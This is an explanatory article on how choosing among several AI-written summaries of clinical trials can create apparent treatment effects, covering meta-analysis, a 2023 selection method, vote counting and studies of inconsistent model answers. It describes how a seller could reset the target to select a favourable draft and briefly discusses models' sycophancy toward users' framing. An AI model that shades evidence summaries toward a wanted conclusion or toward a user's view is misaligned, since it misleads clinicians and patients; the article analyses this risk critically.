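# Choosing among AI-generated summaries of medical evidence: how selection can create apparent treatment effects

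## What does it mean to choose among sampled summaries?

Large language models seldom write the same summary twice, even when given the same clinical trials and the same instructions. A model may write in one draft that a treatment works and in another that the evidence is unclear. Anyone who generates several drafts has to choose which to keep, and that choice affects what readers believe about the treatment. A research team can aim for accuracy by keeping a draft that agrees with a statistical analysis of the trials. But a company, or an author with a favourite hypothesis, can keep generating drafts until one favours the treatment, regardless of the trial results.

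### Systematic reviews and pooled estimates

Most clinical guidelines are based on evidence synthesis, which means gathering all the relevant studies on a question and working out what they show together. Its most rigorous form is the systematic review. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) describes how a team writes a protocol in advance, searches databases, screens every record against fixed criteria, extracts data from the studies that qualify, assesses their quality and combines their results. This takes 67 weeks on average, according to *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2026). Cochrane, an international network of researchers, has a reputation for producing systematic reviews of the highest standard, and studies of automated summaries often use its reviews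 as the answer key.

The combining step is a meta-analysis. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook, divide it into two stages. Reviewers first express every trial's result in the same way, for instance as a risk ratio: the risk of a bad event among treated patients divided by the risk among untreated ones. A risk ratio of 1 means no difference, and 0.80 means a risk 20% lower. They then take a weighted average across the trials, which gives the pooled estimate:

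$$\text{pooled estimate} = \frac{\sum_i Y_i / SE_i^2}{\sum_i 1 / SE_i^2}$$

Here $Y_i$ is the effect in trial $i$ (for risk ratios, its logarithm) and $SE_i$ is the standard error, which measures how imprecise that trial is. A trial with half the standard error of another gets four times the weight, so large trials dominate. This is the simplest version, and random-effects methods also allow the true effect to differ from trial to trial.

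Suppose six small trials compare a drug with placebo for preventing heart attacks, and their pooled risk ratio is 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval (CI) from 0.80 to 1.08. The best single guess is a 7% reduction in risk. The interval covers the effects that are reasonably compatible with the data, from a 20% reduction to an 8% increase, and it includes 1, which means no effect.

The p-value is another way to express the same information. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines it as the probability of a test statistic at least as large as the observed one, if every assumption behind the test were correct, including the assumption of no effect. For the invented drug it is about 0.34. (On the logarithmic scale, the interval implies a standard error of 0.077, and the estimate lies 0.95 standard errors from no effect.) By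 convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is at or below 0.05, which corresponds to a 95% interval that excludes 1, so this result is far from significant.

Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies of how people interpret these quantities in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*. The studies had more than 15,000 participants, including clinicians, researchers and statistics teachers, and misreadings were widespread in every group. A common mistake would be to read the p-value of 0.34 as a 34% chance that the drug does nothing. The calculation assumes that the drug does nothing, so it cannot give the probability that this is true.

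### Why a non-significant result is not a negative one

The most important mistake for summaries is reading "not significant" as "no effect". *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) gives the example of a trial comparing octreotide with sclerotherapy for variceal bleeding. The investigators had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled only 100, which gave them a 5% chance of detecting the difference they considered worthwhile. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though their confidence interval included a difference of up to 20 percentage points in cure rates.

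Several trials that are inconclusive individually can be conclusive when combined. If five studies each have a p-value of 0.10, none is significant, but Greenland and colleagues note that a standard formula for combining them gives 0.01. Something similar happened with trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, after heart attacks. Only five of 24 trials were significant on their own, but the pooled data showed a highly significant 22% reduction in deaths. According to Altman and Bland, doctors took a long time to appreciate streptokinase's value because of the non-significant trials.

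A summary can hide a treatment effect as well as create a false one. It can hide one through vote counting, which means judging a body of evidence by how many of its studies were significant. Language models do this too. Polzak and colleagues give an example in which a model was asked whether continuous chest compression by bystanders leads to better survival than compression with pauses for rescue breaths. None of the three trials found a significant difference, and the model answered "no difference". The Cochrane reviewers had pooled the same trials and found better survival with continuous compression (risk ratio 1.21, 95% CI 1.01 to 1.46).

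For the invented drug, "no clear effect" is a fair conclusion. "The drug has no effect" would be too strong, since a 20% reduction remains possible, and so would "the drug reduces risk." Human reviewers sometimes make the second kind of claim. *Beyond statistical significance*, a survey of 2,337 Cochrane reviews, found 139 cases in which the reviewers stressed a meaningful difference in a non-significant result. In about a quarter of those, they claimed a greater benefit or harm without acknowledging the uncertainty.

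### Where language models write these summaries

Software increasingly writes the sentences that accompany numerical results in medicine. The largest known case is OpenEvidence, a platform that answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (October 2026) reports that it had 703,265 monthly users in the United States in June 2026, up from 355 in January 2024. Clinicians in the study sent it 270 million queries over that period, about half of them on clinical decisions, particularly treatment. The study did not test whether the answers were right. Three of its authors work for OpenEvidence, as the French-language medical site iamedicale noted in *OpenEvidence* (2026).

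Yun, Trikalinos and colleagues (2023) interviewed 16 systematic review experts for *Appraising the Potential Uses and Harms of Large Language Models*. About half thought models would be useful for first drafts, and all agreed that models were not ready to produce reviews directly. The experts were looking at output from early 2023, which is now out of date. Polzak and colleagues note that reviewers can now use research assistants such as Elicit and the Deep Research tools of OpenAI and Google in their work. The US Food and Drug Administration started a pilot of model-assisted scientific review in May 2025. In *ChatGPT-4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain-Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker compared a model with human authors in a blinded randomised trial. Cochrane now runs training on responsible use of AI, and its announcement for an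 October 2026 session, *A framework for selecting and using AI tools*, describes AI tools as increasingly common in evidence synthesis.

### Why one prompt gives many texts

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software then usually samples the next token, meaning it draws one at random according to those probabilities. The model uses the text so far, including that token, to compute the next set of probabilities. If "reduces" is drawn early on where "may" was more likely, the rest of the paragraph tends to be worded just as firmly.

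A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draws are. With scores $z_i$ and temperature $T$, token $i$ has probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose, to simplify heavily, that a draft about the invented drug can continue in only two ways, "no clear effect" or "reduces risk", and that the cautious wording scores 3 points higher. At a temperature of 1, the model writes "reduces risk" in about one in 21 drafts. With the same trials, a temperature of 0.5 lowers that to about one in 400, and a temperature of 2 raises it to almost one in five.

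As the temperature approaches zero, the model always picks the highest-scoring token and should produce the same text each time, though small rounding differences on shared servers can occasionally change it. Beam search also avoids random draws. It keeps a fixed number of partial texts, extends each one, retains only the most probable extensions and repeats until the texts are complete. The resulting candidates are often nearly identical, and some versions penalise overlap to make them more varied.

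### Best-of-n selection and its targets

Suppose someone asks a model for twenty summaries of the six invented trials. The conclusion is "no clear effect" in nineteen drafts and "reduces risk" in one. The reporting share, meaning the fraction of drafts that state a significant effect, is then 1 in 20. This fraction is unrelated to the 0.05 threshold for significance, because a p-value concerns variation among patients, whereas the drafts differ because of how software generates text. Twenty drafts contain no more evidence about the drug than one does. A majority of drafts does not settle what the trials show either, because a model prone to vote counting could make the same mistake nineteen times.

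Best-of-n selection means generating $n$ candidates, scoring each one and keeping the highest:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y_1,\dots,y_n} s(y_i)$$

The scoring rule $s$ can be a computer program, another language model or a person's judgement. Someone who presses "regenerate" until a satisfying answer appears is also choosing among samples, but informally and without fixing $n$ in advance. The choice of $s$ matters most, because different rules can select for quite different qualities.

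The choice can aim to match a result calculated from the trials. The pooled interval for the invented drug includes 1, so a draft scores well if it reports that the trials show no significant effect. Any of the nineteen drafts that do so could be chosen, and the one that differs would be rejected. *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?* (DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues, 2023) proposed a method of this kind to make summaries more accurate, with the option of returning nothing when no candidate fits.

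A general quality score might reward clear prose, good coverage of the trials or resemblance to summaries that readers have liked, without taking the pooled estimate into account. If the score is unrelated to the conclusion, the stray draft has a 1 in 20 chance of being selected. But if the raters prefer decisive sentences to hedged ones, its chances go up, even if nobody intended that.

Finally, the target can be the conclusion somebody wants. A rule that gives one point for "reduces risk" and none for anything else will pick a stray draft that makes this claim whenever one turns up. The drug's seller could use such a rule, and a competitor or an insurer that would rather not pay for the drug could select for "no benefit" in the same way.

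The mechanism is the same in all of these cases. Changing the accuracy method's target from "not significant" to "significant", and nothing else in the program, would make it select favourable summaries. "We generated twenty summaries and selected the best" therefore explains little about a method unless the reader knows what "best" meant. A wanted conclusion can also be true. Someone who hoped to read that continuous chest compression improves survival, and kept regenerating the summary until a draft included that claim, would have reached the same answer as the Cochrane reviewers, but would also have reached it if the pooled data had pointed the other way.

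### False reports and false results

So far, the selection has not changed the data. The pooled risk ratio is still 0.93 (0.80 to 1.08), and the only error is the sentence "the drug reduces risk". A reader who has the pooled estimate can catch this error by comparing the sentence with the interval, but a clinician who sees only a chatbot's paragraph cannot.

Selection can do more harm when the model also carries out the analysis. Each run then involves choosing which trials qualify, which outcome counts and which statistical method to use, so different runs can give different pooled estimates. Suppose one run on the invented trials leaves out the two in which the drug did worst, on the grounds that their follow-up was short, and arrives at 0.82 (0.68 to 0.99). Somebody who keeps only that run has a false result. The sentence "the drug reduces risk" now matches the estimate, so a reader can't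 detect the error by comparing them.

Even honest reviewers have considerable room for such choices. Deeks and colleagues note that reviewers can calculate a risk ratio for an event happening or for it not happening, and that the two can give very different summary results. They also advise against choosing the effect measure that looks most consistent in the data at hand, because that can make the pooled estimate seem more precise than it is.

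A false report misdescribes a valid p-value, in this case 0.34, whereas in a false result the p-value itself is invalid. According to Greenland and colleagues, any test assumes, among other things, that nobody used the intermediate results to decide which analysis to present. An analyst who keeps the run with the smallest p-value breaks that assumption, so the p-value in the summary no longer measures how surprising the data would be if the drug did nothing.

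## How does matching a summary to a target finding work?

DeYoung and colleagues proposed selection to fix a weakness they had measured in language models. They tested whether models can combine conflicting inputs into one accurate conclusion, using film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes and about 2,600 Cochrane reviews covering 16,500 clinical trials. The models only partly succeeded. Their conclusions could change when the same trials were presented in a different order, and often stayed the same when the evidence changed. For 139 reviews with conflicting trials, the researchers deleted trials so that the meta-analysis should switch between significant and not significant. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, matched the expected result 53% of the time, close to chance.

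But a better summary was often among the drafts that a model rated highly. This suggested generating several summaries and having a program pick the one whose conclusion fits the evidence. Oved and Levy had built a similar system for product reviews in 2021, but they selected for plausibility, using a vote designed to mimic human preferences. DeYoung and colleagues selected for a specific finding, so their paper is the starting point for target matching in medical summaries.

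The experiments used a June 2023 version of GPT-4 and about a dozen smaller models trained or adapted for the task, such as Google's Pegasus. All are now obsolete, so the scores are a poor guide to current models, but the procedure works with any model that can write several drafts.

### From trials to a target

Each trial $j$ in a review has some property $z_j$ that the summary ought to reflect, and $Z$ is the set of these values for all $n$ trials. A function $G$ combines them into the value the summary should convey. DeYoung and colleagues take it to be a weighted mean:

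$$z = G(Z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha_j z_j$$

For a film, $z_j$ records whether critic $j$ liked it, and with equal weights $z$ is the share of favourable reviews. For clinical trials, the natural choice would be effect sizes weighted by precision, as in a meta-analysis. But the system works from the text of the trial reports and doesn't extract those numbers. It sets $z_j$ to 1 if a report states a significant effect and to 0 otherwise, weights all trials equally and goes with the majority. The full procedure has five steps:

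1. The summarising model writes five candidate summaries.
2. A classifier called RobotReviewer labels each trial report "significant effect" or "no significant effect".
3. The majority label becomes the target, $t$.
4. RobotReviewer labels the five candidates in the same way.
5. The program keeps the candidate that carries the target label. If there are several, it keeps the one the summarising model considers most probable, and if there are none, it abstains.

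With $C$ for the set of candidates, $X$ for the trial reports and $g$ for the classifier, the last step is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in C,\ g(y)=t} p(y \mid X)$$

Selection only works if the candidates differ. For the smaller models, DeYoung and colleagues used diverse beam search, which penalises overlap between candidates. For GPT-4, they drew five samples at a temperature of 0.6, a fairly cautious setting. At that temperature, the model in the two-way example from the previous section would produce the stray "reduces risk" draft about once in 150 attempts. The researchers also tried to steer the text towards the target as the model wrote it, but the results often read badly.

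If none of the six invented trials from the previous section is significant on its own, the vote gives the same target as the pooled estimate would, although the program never calculates that estimate.

### How accurately RobotReviewer labels a text

Two of the five steps depend on RobotReviewer. *Evidence Inference 2.0* (DeYoung, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) describes the type of classifier involved. Doctors read 3,346 trial articles and answered 12,616 questions about whether a treatment significantly increased an outcome, significantly decreased it or made no significant difference to it, compared with an alternative. One model then learned to find the sentence in an article most likely to contain the answer, and a second learned to classify that sentence.

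The pipeline reached a macro-F1 of 0.780. The F1 for a single label is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of its assignments of that label that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases it finds). Macro-F1 averages this over the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. When the true label was "no significant difference", the pipeline was right 84% of the time and reported a significant effect the other 16%. For significant decreases, it was right 68% of the time and gave the opposite direction 16% of the time.

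Whole summaries are harder to label because they tend to cover several outcomes and use hedged language. DeYoung and colleagues ran RobotReviewer on the summaries written by Cochrane's own reviewers and compared its labels with the meta-analyses. Macro-F1 was 0.577 and accuracy was 68.6%, which they call a reasonable if weak measure. "Weak" is fair, because only 31% to 35% of the reviews, depending on the portion of the dataset, had a significant result. A program that always answered "not significant" would therefore have an accuracy of 65% to 69%, though its macro-F1 would be only about 0.40.

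The classifier causes only some of the mismatch, because a human summary can also depart from the meta-analysis. One of the paper's examples involves both problems. Two trials tested ibuprofen for migraine in children, and the meta-analysis found a significant benefit. The Cochrane reviewers wrote that low-quality evidence from two small trials "shows that ibuprofen appears to improve pain freedom". RobotReviewer labelled this "no significant difference". It gave the same label to one of the two trial reports, in which children improved twice as often on ibuprofen as on placebo. The other report got a different label, so there was no majority among the trials either.

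Classifiers have improved a lot since then. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (Li, 2026) reports a macro-F1 of 0.925 on the test questions from *Evidence Inference 2.0*, using a model that runs on a laptop. Among the 80% of answers with the highest model confidence, 2.6% were wrong. The model still answers one precise question about one trial, so the result doesn't show how well it would label a whole summary. But steps 2 and 4 would probably be more reliable today than in 2023.

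### Results on Cochrane reviews

The scores below compare RobotReviewer's label for each summary with the result of the meta-analysis. For the last column, DeYoung and colleagues replaced the majority vote with the true finding to see how often a suitable draft existed.

| Summaries | Macro-F1 | Accuracy | Abstained | Abstained with true finding as target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.577 | 68.6% | – | – |
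| GPT-4, one draft | 0.628 | 64.0% | – | – |
| GPT-4, best of five samples | 0.653 | 64.0% | 45% | 41% |
| Pegasus, one draft | 0.568 | 71.4% | – | – |
| Pegasus, diverse beam search | 0.633 | 67.6% | 36% | 22% |
| Pegasus, ordinary beam search | 0.688 | 77.4% | 45% | 26% |

Selection improved GPT-4's results only slightly. Macro-F1 rose by 0.025, accuracy did not change, and the system returned nothing for almost half of the reviews. Pegasus's macro-F1 rose more, but its accuracy fell with diverse beam search.

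GPT-4's single drafts scored a higher macro-F1 than the human summaries, but they weren't necessarily better. DeYoung and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's formulaic style may explain the difference, since it tended to open with a strong, direct statement about whether the treatment worked. Such a statement is easy to classify, unlike the ibuprofen summary with its "low quality evidence" and "appears to".

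Another problem with the before-and-after comparison is that the single-draft scores cover all the reviews, while the scores after selection cover only those for which the system returned a summary. If the system tends to abstain on difficult reviews, the average rises even when no individual summary improves.

### One classifier in three roles

RobotReviewer sets the target, selects the candidate and grades the result. The program returns a summary only if its label equals the majority vote. The grader then applies the same classifier to the same text, gets the same label and compares it with the meta-analysis. A returned summary's label therefore matches the meta-analysis exactly when the vote does, and the summary's wording has no further influence on the score. DeYoung and colleagues do not state this, but it follows from the procedure.

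The 0.653 for GPT-4 measures how well a vote over RobotReviewer's trial labels agrees with the meta-analysis, on the 55% of reviews where some draft had the label that won the vote. It doesn't measure whether readers would draw the right conclusion from those summaries. A draft stating that a drug "appears to improve" survival could be labeled "no significant effect", as the ibuprofen summary was, and count as correct whenever the vote and the meta-analysis were both null.

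This also explains the odd pattern for Pegasus. The vote depends only on the trial reports, so it is the same whichever search method produced the drafts. The gap between 0.633 and 0.688 can come only from which reviews the system abstained on. Ordinary beam search produced more uniform drafts and more abstentions, and the vote happened to be right more often on the remaining reviews. Of the 12 models tested both ways, 8 had a higher macro-F1 with ordinary beam search, and all 12 abstained more with it.

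When the target is the true finding, every returned summary scores perfectly by construction, so the paper doesn't report macro-F1 or accuracy for that condition. It reports only abstention and word overlap with the human summaries.

### When the vote contradicts the pooled estimate

If the score depends on the vote, it matters how well the vote reflects the evidence. In *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, another chapter of Cochrane's handbook, McKenzie and Brennan (2024) call vote counting based on statistical significance "unacceptable". In their example, two studies find exactly the same effect, but only one is large enough for the effect to be significant, so the vote is one for and one against.

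Two invented bodies of evidence show that the error can go in either direction. The pooled estimates use the inverse-variance formula from the previous section.

| Trials | Each trial's risk ratio (95% CI) | Significant trials | Pooled risk ratio (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of equal size | 0.80 (0.62 to 1.03) | 0 of 5 | 0.80 (0.71 to 0.90) |
| Two small, one large | Small: 0.50 (0.28 to 0.90); large: 1.00 (0.91 to 1.10) | 2 of 3 | 0.96 (0.88 to 1.06) |

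In the first case, each trial has a p-value of about 0.09, and their combined p-value is about 0.0001. The vote still sets the target to "no significant effect". If the model writes four drafts that correctly report a reduction in risk and one that misses it, the program discards the four and keeps the one. In the second case, two small trials outvote a large trial that found no effect, and the program looks for a draft that claims an effect. A random-effects analysis gives the small trials more influence and moves the estimate to 0.67, but the interval (0.38 to 1.17) still includes 1. The online text *Why vote-counting is bad* gives a similar example, in which two studies that found an effect, with 50 participants in total, outvote one study of 550 that found almost none.

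McKenzie and Brennan cite a result by Hedges and Vevea that the power of conventional vote counting, meaning its chance of detecting a real effect, tends towards zero as studies accumulate, unless the studies are large and the effect is at least moderate. For example, suppose a drug works and each trial has a 30% chance of reaching significance. The chance that most of the trials reach significance is 22% with three trials and 5% with fifteen. A meta-analysis of the same trials would detect the effect about 70% of the time with three trials and almost always with fifteen.

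The handbook accepts one kind of vote. Reviewers who lack the data for a meta-analysis may count how many trials point towards benefit and how many towards harm, ignoring significance, and test whether the split differs from half and half. This gives no estimate of the size of the effect and still treats small and large trials alike, but it would have given the right answer for the five equal trials, all of which favour the drug. (Five out of five is too few for a two-sided sign test to reach 0.05, so the evidence would look weaker than it is.)

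RobotReviewer's labels, as the system uses them, also don't record the direction of an effect, so "significant effect" covers both benefit and harm. If trials found that a drug significantly lowered the death rate, a draft stating that the drug significantly raises it would still match the target.

The simplest fix is to take the target from a meta-analysis when one exists, as DeYoung and colleagues did in the condition that used the true finding. But a team with a finished meta-analysis has already done most of the difficult work and needs the model only to describe the result. The majority vote was meant for cases where nobody has pooled the trials yet, and in those cases nobody can check whether the vote is right.

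### Film reviews and the one human check

For summaries of film reviews, a vote among critics is the right target. Rotten Tomatoes scores each film by the share of critics who liked it, and its staff write a short consensus to accompany the score. DeYoung and colleagues estimated this share by using one small language model to classify each critic's review as positive or not. A second model scored the sentiment of each candidate summary, and the program kept the candidate whose score was closest to the estimate.

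The paper illustrates this with the comedy *You Don't Mess with the Zohan*, where the target was 37% favourable. The five candidates scored between 0.24 and 0.43, and the program chose the one at 0.41. As printed, the chosen text breaks off mid-sentence after "The script". The rule scored only sentiment, so it did not penalise the unfinished sentence.

The gains were larger than for the medical summaries. With Pegasus, the correlation between the summaries' sentiment and the films' actual scores rose from 0.730 to 0.835, almost the same as the 0.836 for summaries written by the website's staff. With GPT-4, it rose from 0.900 to 0.924. Word overlap with the staff summaries fell slightly for both models. Since the same model selected the candidates and measured the result, some of the improvement could again come from the measurement.

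Two of the researchers compared 100 pairs of film summaries by PRIMERA, a model designed for summarising several documents at once. One summary in each pair came from the standard method and the other from selection, and the judges did not know which was which. They preferred the selected summaries as a better match for the sentiment of the staff's version (p = 0.003), with moderate agreement between the two judges. The pairs came from the fifth of films where the two methods differed most, so the result shows that selection helps when it makes a large difference, but not how much it helps for a typical film. The researchers report no such comparison for the medical summaries, where there was a stronger case for one.

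### The case for abstention

Most summarising systems always return a summary. DeYoung and colleagues argue that in medicine it is much better to return nothing than a misleading account of the evidence, and they borrow the term "cautious" for a system that can decline. They also consider abstention useful elsewhere, such as when a text is toxic or contains claims that are hard to verify, and they expect users to differ in how much abstention they will accept. At an abstention rate of 45%, a review team would still have to write almost half of its summaries by hand.

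When the system abstains, the user cannot tell whether the drafts were all wrong, the classifier mislabelled them, or the drafts were right and the vote was wrong. The vote is wrong for the five equal trials, so if all five drafts correctly report a benefit, the system rejects them and abstains. Thin evidence does not itself make the system abstain. Two tiny trials with significant results would give it a clear target, and it would return a confident summary if one of the drafts supplied it.

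*Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*, a benchmark from November 2026, bases abstention on the evidence instead, so readers can learn something about the research from an abstention, which they cannot in the 2023 system. The process first classifies what a set of abstracts shows about a question. If the abstracts do not establish the relationship in question, perhaps because the studies measured a related but different outcome, the prescribed answer is a fixed statement of abstention. A reported null finding counts as evidence and does not trigger abstention. If the abstracts conflict, a model writes one candidate answer per relevant abstract, marks which abstracts support or challenge each candidate, and ranks the candidates to propose a reference answer for review.

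DeYoung and colleagues acknowledge other limits of their method. It needs an outside model that can measure the property of interest. It corrects the output without changing the underlying model, so it can't supply a good summary that the model never writes. They tested it only on English texts and mostly with models of modest size. The method also optimises one property, which may make the summary worse in other ways that readers care about.

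### What later researchers did with the idea

In 2025, Polzak and colleagues tested 24 newer models on findings from 100 systematic reviews, giving each model the studies behind the finding. They concluded that models could not yet reliably match the reviewers' conclusions, and that larger models were not consistently better. That was more than a year ago, so current models may well do better.

Later systems still generate several drafts and choose among them, but usually on general quality. In *Multi2* (2025), a model votes for the best of several summaries on clarity, accuracy, conciseness and completeness, without using a target finding. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (Ri, Deas and McKeown, 2025) tested a system that wrote nine summaries of political opinion and kept the one that scored highest for covering a side's main arguments without adding unsupported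 ones. This beat more elaborate prompting, including having several models debate and having one model revise its own work. The study also avoided part of the circularity in the 2023 experiments by using one model to score drafts for selection and different models, as well as people, to evaluate the results.

*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2023 paper and also uses film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, but it does not select among summaries. Its system extracts each critic's opinion on aspects such as plot and pacing, calculates the combined position that disagrees least with the critics overall, and only then has a language model put that position into words. LLaMA-3B, a small model, benefited most. It scored 1.2 out of 10 for preserving disagreements between critics when it reconciled the reviews itself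 using a method called Fusion-of-N, and 6.4 when the position was calculated beforehand. Stronger models such as GPT-5 could do reasonably well without this help. A language model graded the summaries, but the researchers also inspected summaries of 50 films themselves and saw the same pattern.

In medicine, the equivalent would be to calculate the pooled estimate first and then have the model describe it. The estimate would no longer depend on which draft was chosen, although the model could still describe it badly. None of these works repeats the Cochrane experiment with the original method and a current model.

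### Replacing the target with a wanted conclusion

In the 2023 procedure, the trials affect the choice between drafts only through the target $t$. Someone who wants a favourable summary can set $t$ to "significant effect" and skip the vote:

$$t = \text{majority}\{g(x_1),\dots,g(x_n)\} \quad\longrightarrow\quad t = \text{"significant effect"}$$

All other steps stay the same. DeYoung and colleagues ran the program with two targets, the vote and the true finding, but they did not run this version.

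The program would still choose the most natural-sounding draft that carries the wanted label, so the output need not look strained. If the program abstains, an honest user has a reason to write the summary by hand, while a seller learns that none of the five drafts was useful and that it may be worth generating five more.

The abstention rates give some idea of how often five drafts would be enough. There are only two labels, so if none of the five drafts has the true one, they all have the false one. With GPT-4, this happened in 41% of reviews, so in at least that share, all five drafts had the same finding as far as RobotReviewer could tell. Selecting among those drafts could not have produced the true finding, and anyone who wanted the false one could have used the first draft. In the other 59%, at least one draft had the true label, but the figures don't show how many of those reviews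 also had a draft with the false one.

The 41% is approximate. GPT-4's single drafts had the wrong label in 36% of reviews, and five drafts from the same process cannot all be wrong more often than a single draft is. Different sampling settings or a different set of reviews could explain the gap. RobotReviewer's errors matter more, because it may have given the same label to drafts that a clinician would read differently, or different labels to drafts with the same meaning.

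## How often do summaries of the same trials disagree?

Selection can change the conclusion only if the drafts disagree, and GPT-4's drafts often agreed in the 2023 experiments. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models. When a model was given the same question and the same trial abstracts twice, its two answers agreed on the direction of the evidence about 76% of the time. When one question asked whether a treatment works and the other asked whether it doesn't, agreement fell to 72%.

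The researchers wanted to know how much wording matters, but the 76% agreement rate is more important for selection. Almost one pair of answers in four disagreed when only the random draws differed.

### Asking the same question twice

Yun and colleagues used 368 Cochrane reviews averaging 4.8 trials. Each prompt contained the abstracts of all the trials in a review, a question such as "Does meditation therapy work for anxiety disorders?" and an instruction to answer in 150 words with citations. The models did not search for evidence themselves. The newest models were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are no longer current. The others were two of Meta's Llama models, two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 and two sizes of HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model. All ran at their default temperature settings.

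A ninth model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged the answers. For each review it had a fixed question about one outcome, for example whether fewer patients had symptoms on the treatment than on placebo. It labeled each answer "higher", "lower", "same" or "uncertain". Two answers agreed if they got the same label.

An agreement rate says something about the reporting share, $r$. If there were only two possible conclusions, two independent drafts would disagree with probability

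$$P(\text{disagree}) = 2r(1-r)$$

The observed 23.8% disagreement rate could arise if the drafts of every review split 14% to 86% between two conclusions. It could also arise if 52% of reviews always produced the same conclusion and the other 48% split evenly. In the first case, someone looking for a particular conclusion could eventually find it in every review. In the second, they would never find it in many reviews. Distinguishing these cases would take many drafts of each review, rather than two.

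### How much of the disagreement comes from the judge

Some of the 24% disagreement is probably the judge's error. If the models never changed their conclusions, but the judge read only 87% of answers correctly and made random mistakes on the rest, it would still find only 76% agreement.

Yun and colleagues tested the judge on 216 questions from MedEvidence, a benchmark that Polzak and colleagues built from Cochrane reviews, and it got 66.7% right. That test is harder than judging, because the model has to draw a conclusion from several abstracts instead of reading one finished answer. The model is therefore probably more accurate as a judge, but nobody systematically checked its labels against human readers. Its mistakes are also unlikely to be random, because two answers from the same model tend to be similar. The judge may misread both in the same way and count them as agreeing.

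A pair in which one answer is labeled "same" and the other "uncertain" also counts as a disagreement, even though neither answer reports a benefit. The judge also had to label every answer on the same outcome, whatever the original question was. An answer to "Is inositol worth the money for depressive disorders?" might contain little about that outcome but would still get a label. The share of pairs in which one answer reports a benefit and the other doesn't is therefore probably well below 24%.

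### Changing the question

The framing experiment used 16 question templates, each in a positive and a negative version. Some were neutral questions about effectiveness, safety or cost. Others mentioned someone else's opinion, such as a friend who said the treatment "worked great" or "didn't work". Four formed a conversation in which the user asks about the treatment, mentions favourable testimonials, suggests it must be safe, and then thanks the model for recommending it. In the negative version, the user becomes steadily more convinced that the treatment is useless or dangerous.

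| Questions | Same question twice | Opposite framings |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 templates | 76.2% | 72.0% |
| Single questions | 75.4% | 72.4% |
| Four-turn conversations | 78.4% | 70.7% |
| Two templates in technical language | 76.1% | 71.5% |
| The same two in plain language | 75.5% | 71.9% |

Agreement fell in all eight models. The gap was 3 points for single questions and almost 8 for conversations. In conversations, it generally widened from turn to turn, except in GPT-5.1 and the larger HuatuoGPT-o1. Replacing medical terms with everyday ones ("womb cancer" for "uterine carcinosarcoma") made no measurable difference.

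The overall effect has an odds ratio of 0.80 and is highly statistically significant. However, the regression treats about 94,000 pairs of answers as independent even though they all come from the same 368 reviews, so the real uncertainty is greater than the p-value implies. The judge might also find answers to negative questions harder to label, since "it is not ineffective" is easy to misread. But the effect is probably real, because it is consistent across models.

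Rewording the question, like pressing "regenerate", can therefore help someone get the conclusion they want. Yun and colleagues connect the effect of rewording with sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users, but they counted contradictions and did not measure whether the answers moved towards the user's view.

### Opposite conclusions in similar words

Such disagreements are hard to spot by comparing texts. Yun and colleagues also used a model trained on medical literature to score how similar the paired answers were in meaning, with 1 meaning identical. Pairs with opposite framings scored at most 0.03 lower than pairs from the same question.

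In *MedMeta*, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) had models write the conclusions of 81 published meta-analyses from the abstracts of the original studies. In one condition, they reversed the factual claims in every abstract. All the models repeated the false claims in fluent conclusions, and the average grade for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 3.16 to 1.01 out of 5. Yet BERTScore, a standard measure of how closely two texts match in meaning, was 0.855 for the conclusions based on the true abstracts and 0.845 for those based on the reversed ones. A program that uses BERTScore to check drafts for consistency could easily pass two that contradict each other.

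### Changing the order of the trials

DeYoung and colleagues tested whether the order of the trials in a prompt, which has no bearing on what the trials show, affected the summary's conclusion. They shuffled the trials in each review 100 times and had a model write a summary for each order. GPT-4 cost more to run, so they gave it only ten orders for each of 100 sets of inputs. RobotReviewer then labelled the summaries, as in the selection experiments.

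If the order of the trials made no difference, either all of a review's summaries would report a significant effect or none would. DeYoung and colleagues measured disagreement with entropy, which is zero when all the summaries agree and highest when they split evenly. They looked at reviews where the meta-analysis had found a significant effect, so any split means that some orders led to summaries that missed it. The spread was wide for most of the models and smaller for GPT-4. They plot the distribution but give no average rate of flipping, so their result cannot be compared with the 76%. The smaller models used beam search instead of random draws, so the shuffling alone must have changed their summaries.

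Polzak and colleagues later randomised the order of the studies for the best models on MedEvidence and found no significant change in accuracy. This is encouraging, but individual answers can change without affecting accuracy if similar numbers switch from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

Changing the instructions had a larger effect. Polzak and colleagues wrote a prompt that told models to summarise each study's design and grade its evidence before answering. This raised the accuracy of the five weakest models, but DeepSeek V3, the best model with the basic prompt, lost nearly 20% in accuracy. A substantial share of its answers must have changed even though the studies were the same.

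### Rating the same study five times

Models also vary in the judgements that reviewers make before reaching a conclusion. One is a study's risk of bias, which is the likelihood that flaws in its methods distorted its result. A review team that rates an inconvenient study as high risk may give it less weight or leave it out.

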